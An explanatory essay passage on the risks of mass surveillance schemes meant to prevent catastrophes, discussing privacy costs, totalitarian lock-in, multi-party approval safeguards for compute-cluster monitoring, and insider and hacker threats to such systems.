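A tag that can record someone assembling a bomb also records medical appointments, arguments at home and meetings with a lawyer. Most people under surveillance would never have considered a crime, and many would behave differently because they knew an official might be watching. Monitoring only computers would be less intrusive, but many people's phones contain most of the same information.

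The same equipment could find dissidents as easily as bomb-makers. A government that controlled it could stop an opposition movement at its first meeting, including one to abolish the surveillance, so a mistake in setting up the system might be impossible to correct. Bostrom warns that building the means for totalitarian rule is a risk even if nobody intends to use them, and suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any access to the data.

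Baker and colleagues take similar precautions for a much smaller system. They would restrict monitoring to large clusters and require several parties to approve any use of the equipment to shut down chips. They also advise against developing better lie detectors for interviews because governments could abuse them. A limit on where monitoring takes place is easier to check than a promise not to misuse it. If the monitoring equipment exists only in large data centres, officials cannot use it to monitor a private citizen's laptop.

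Spies and criminals would also want access to the system. Salt Typhoon's hackers found lists of wiretaps in telephone companies' networks, and a worldwide archive of video would be worth far more to them. If each of the 34 million staff had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of selling access, about 340 would do so every year. An intruder who could alter the feeds as well as read them could hide a forbidden project from the officials looking for it.
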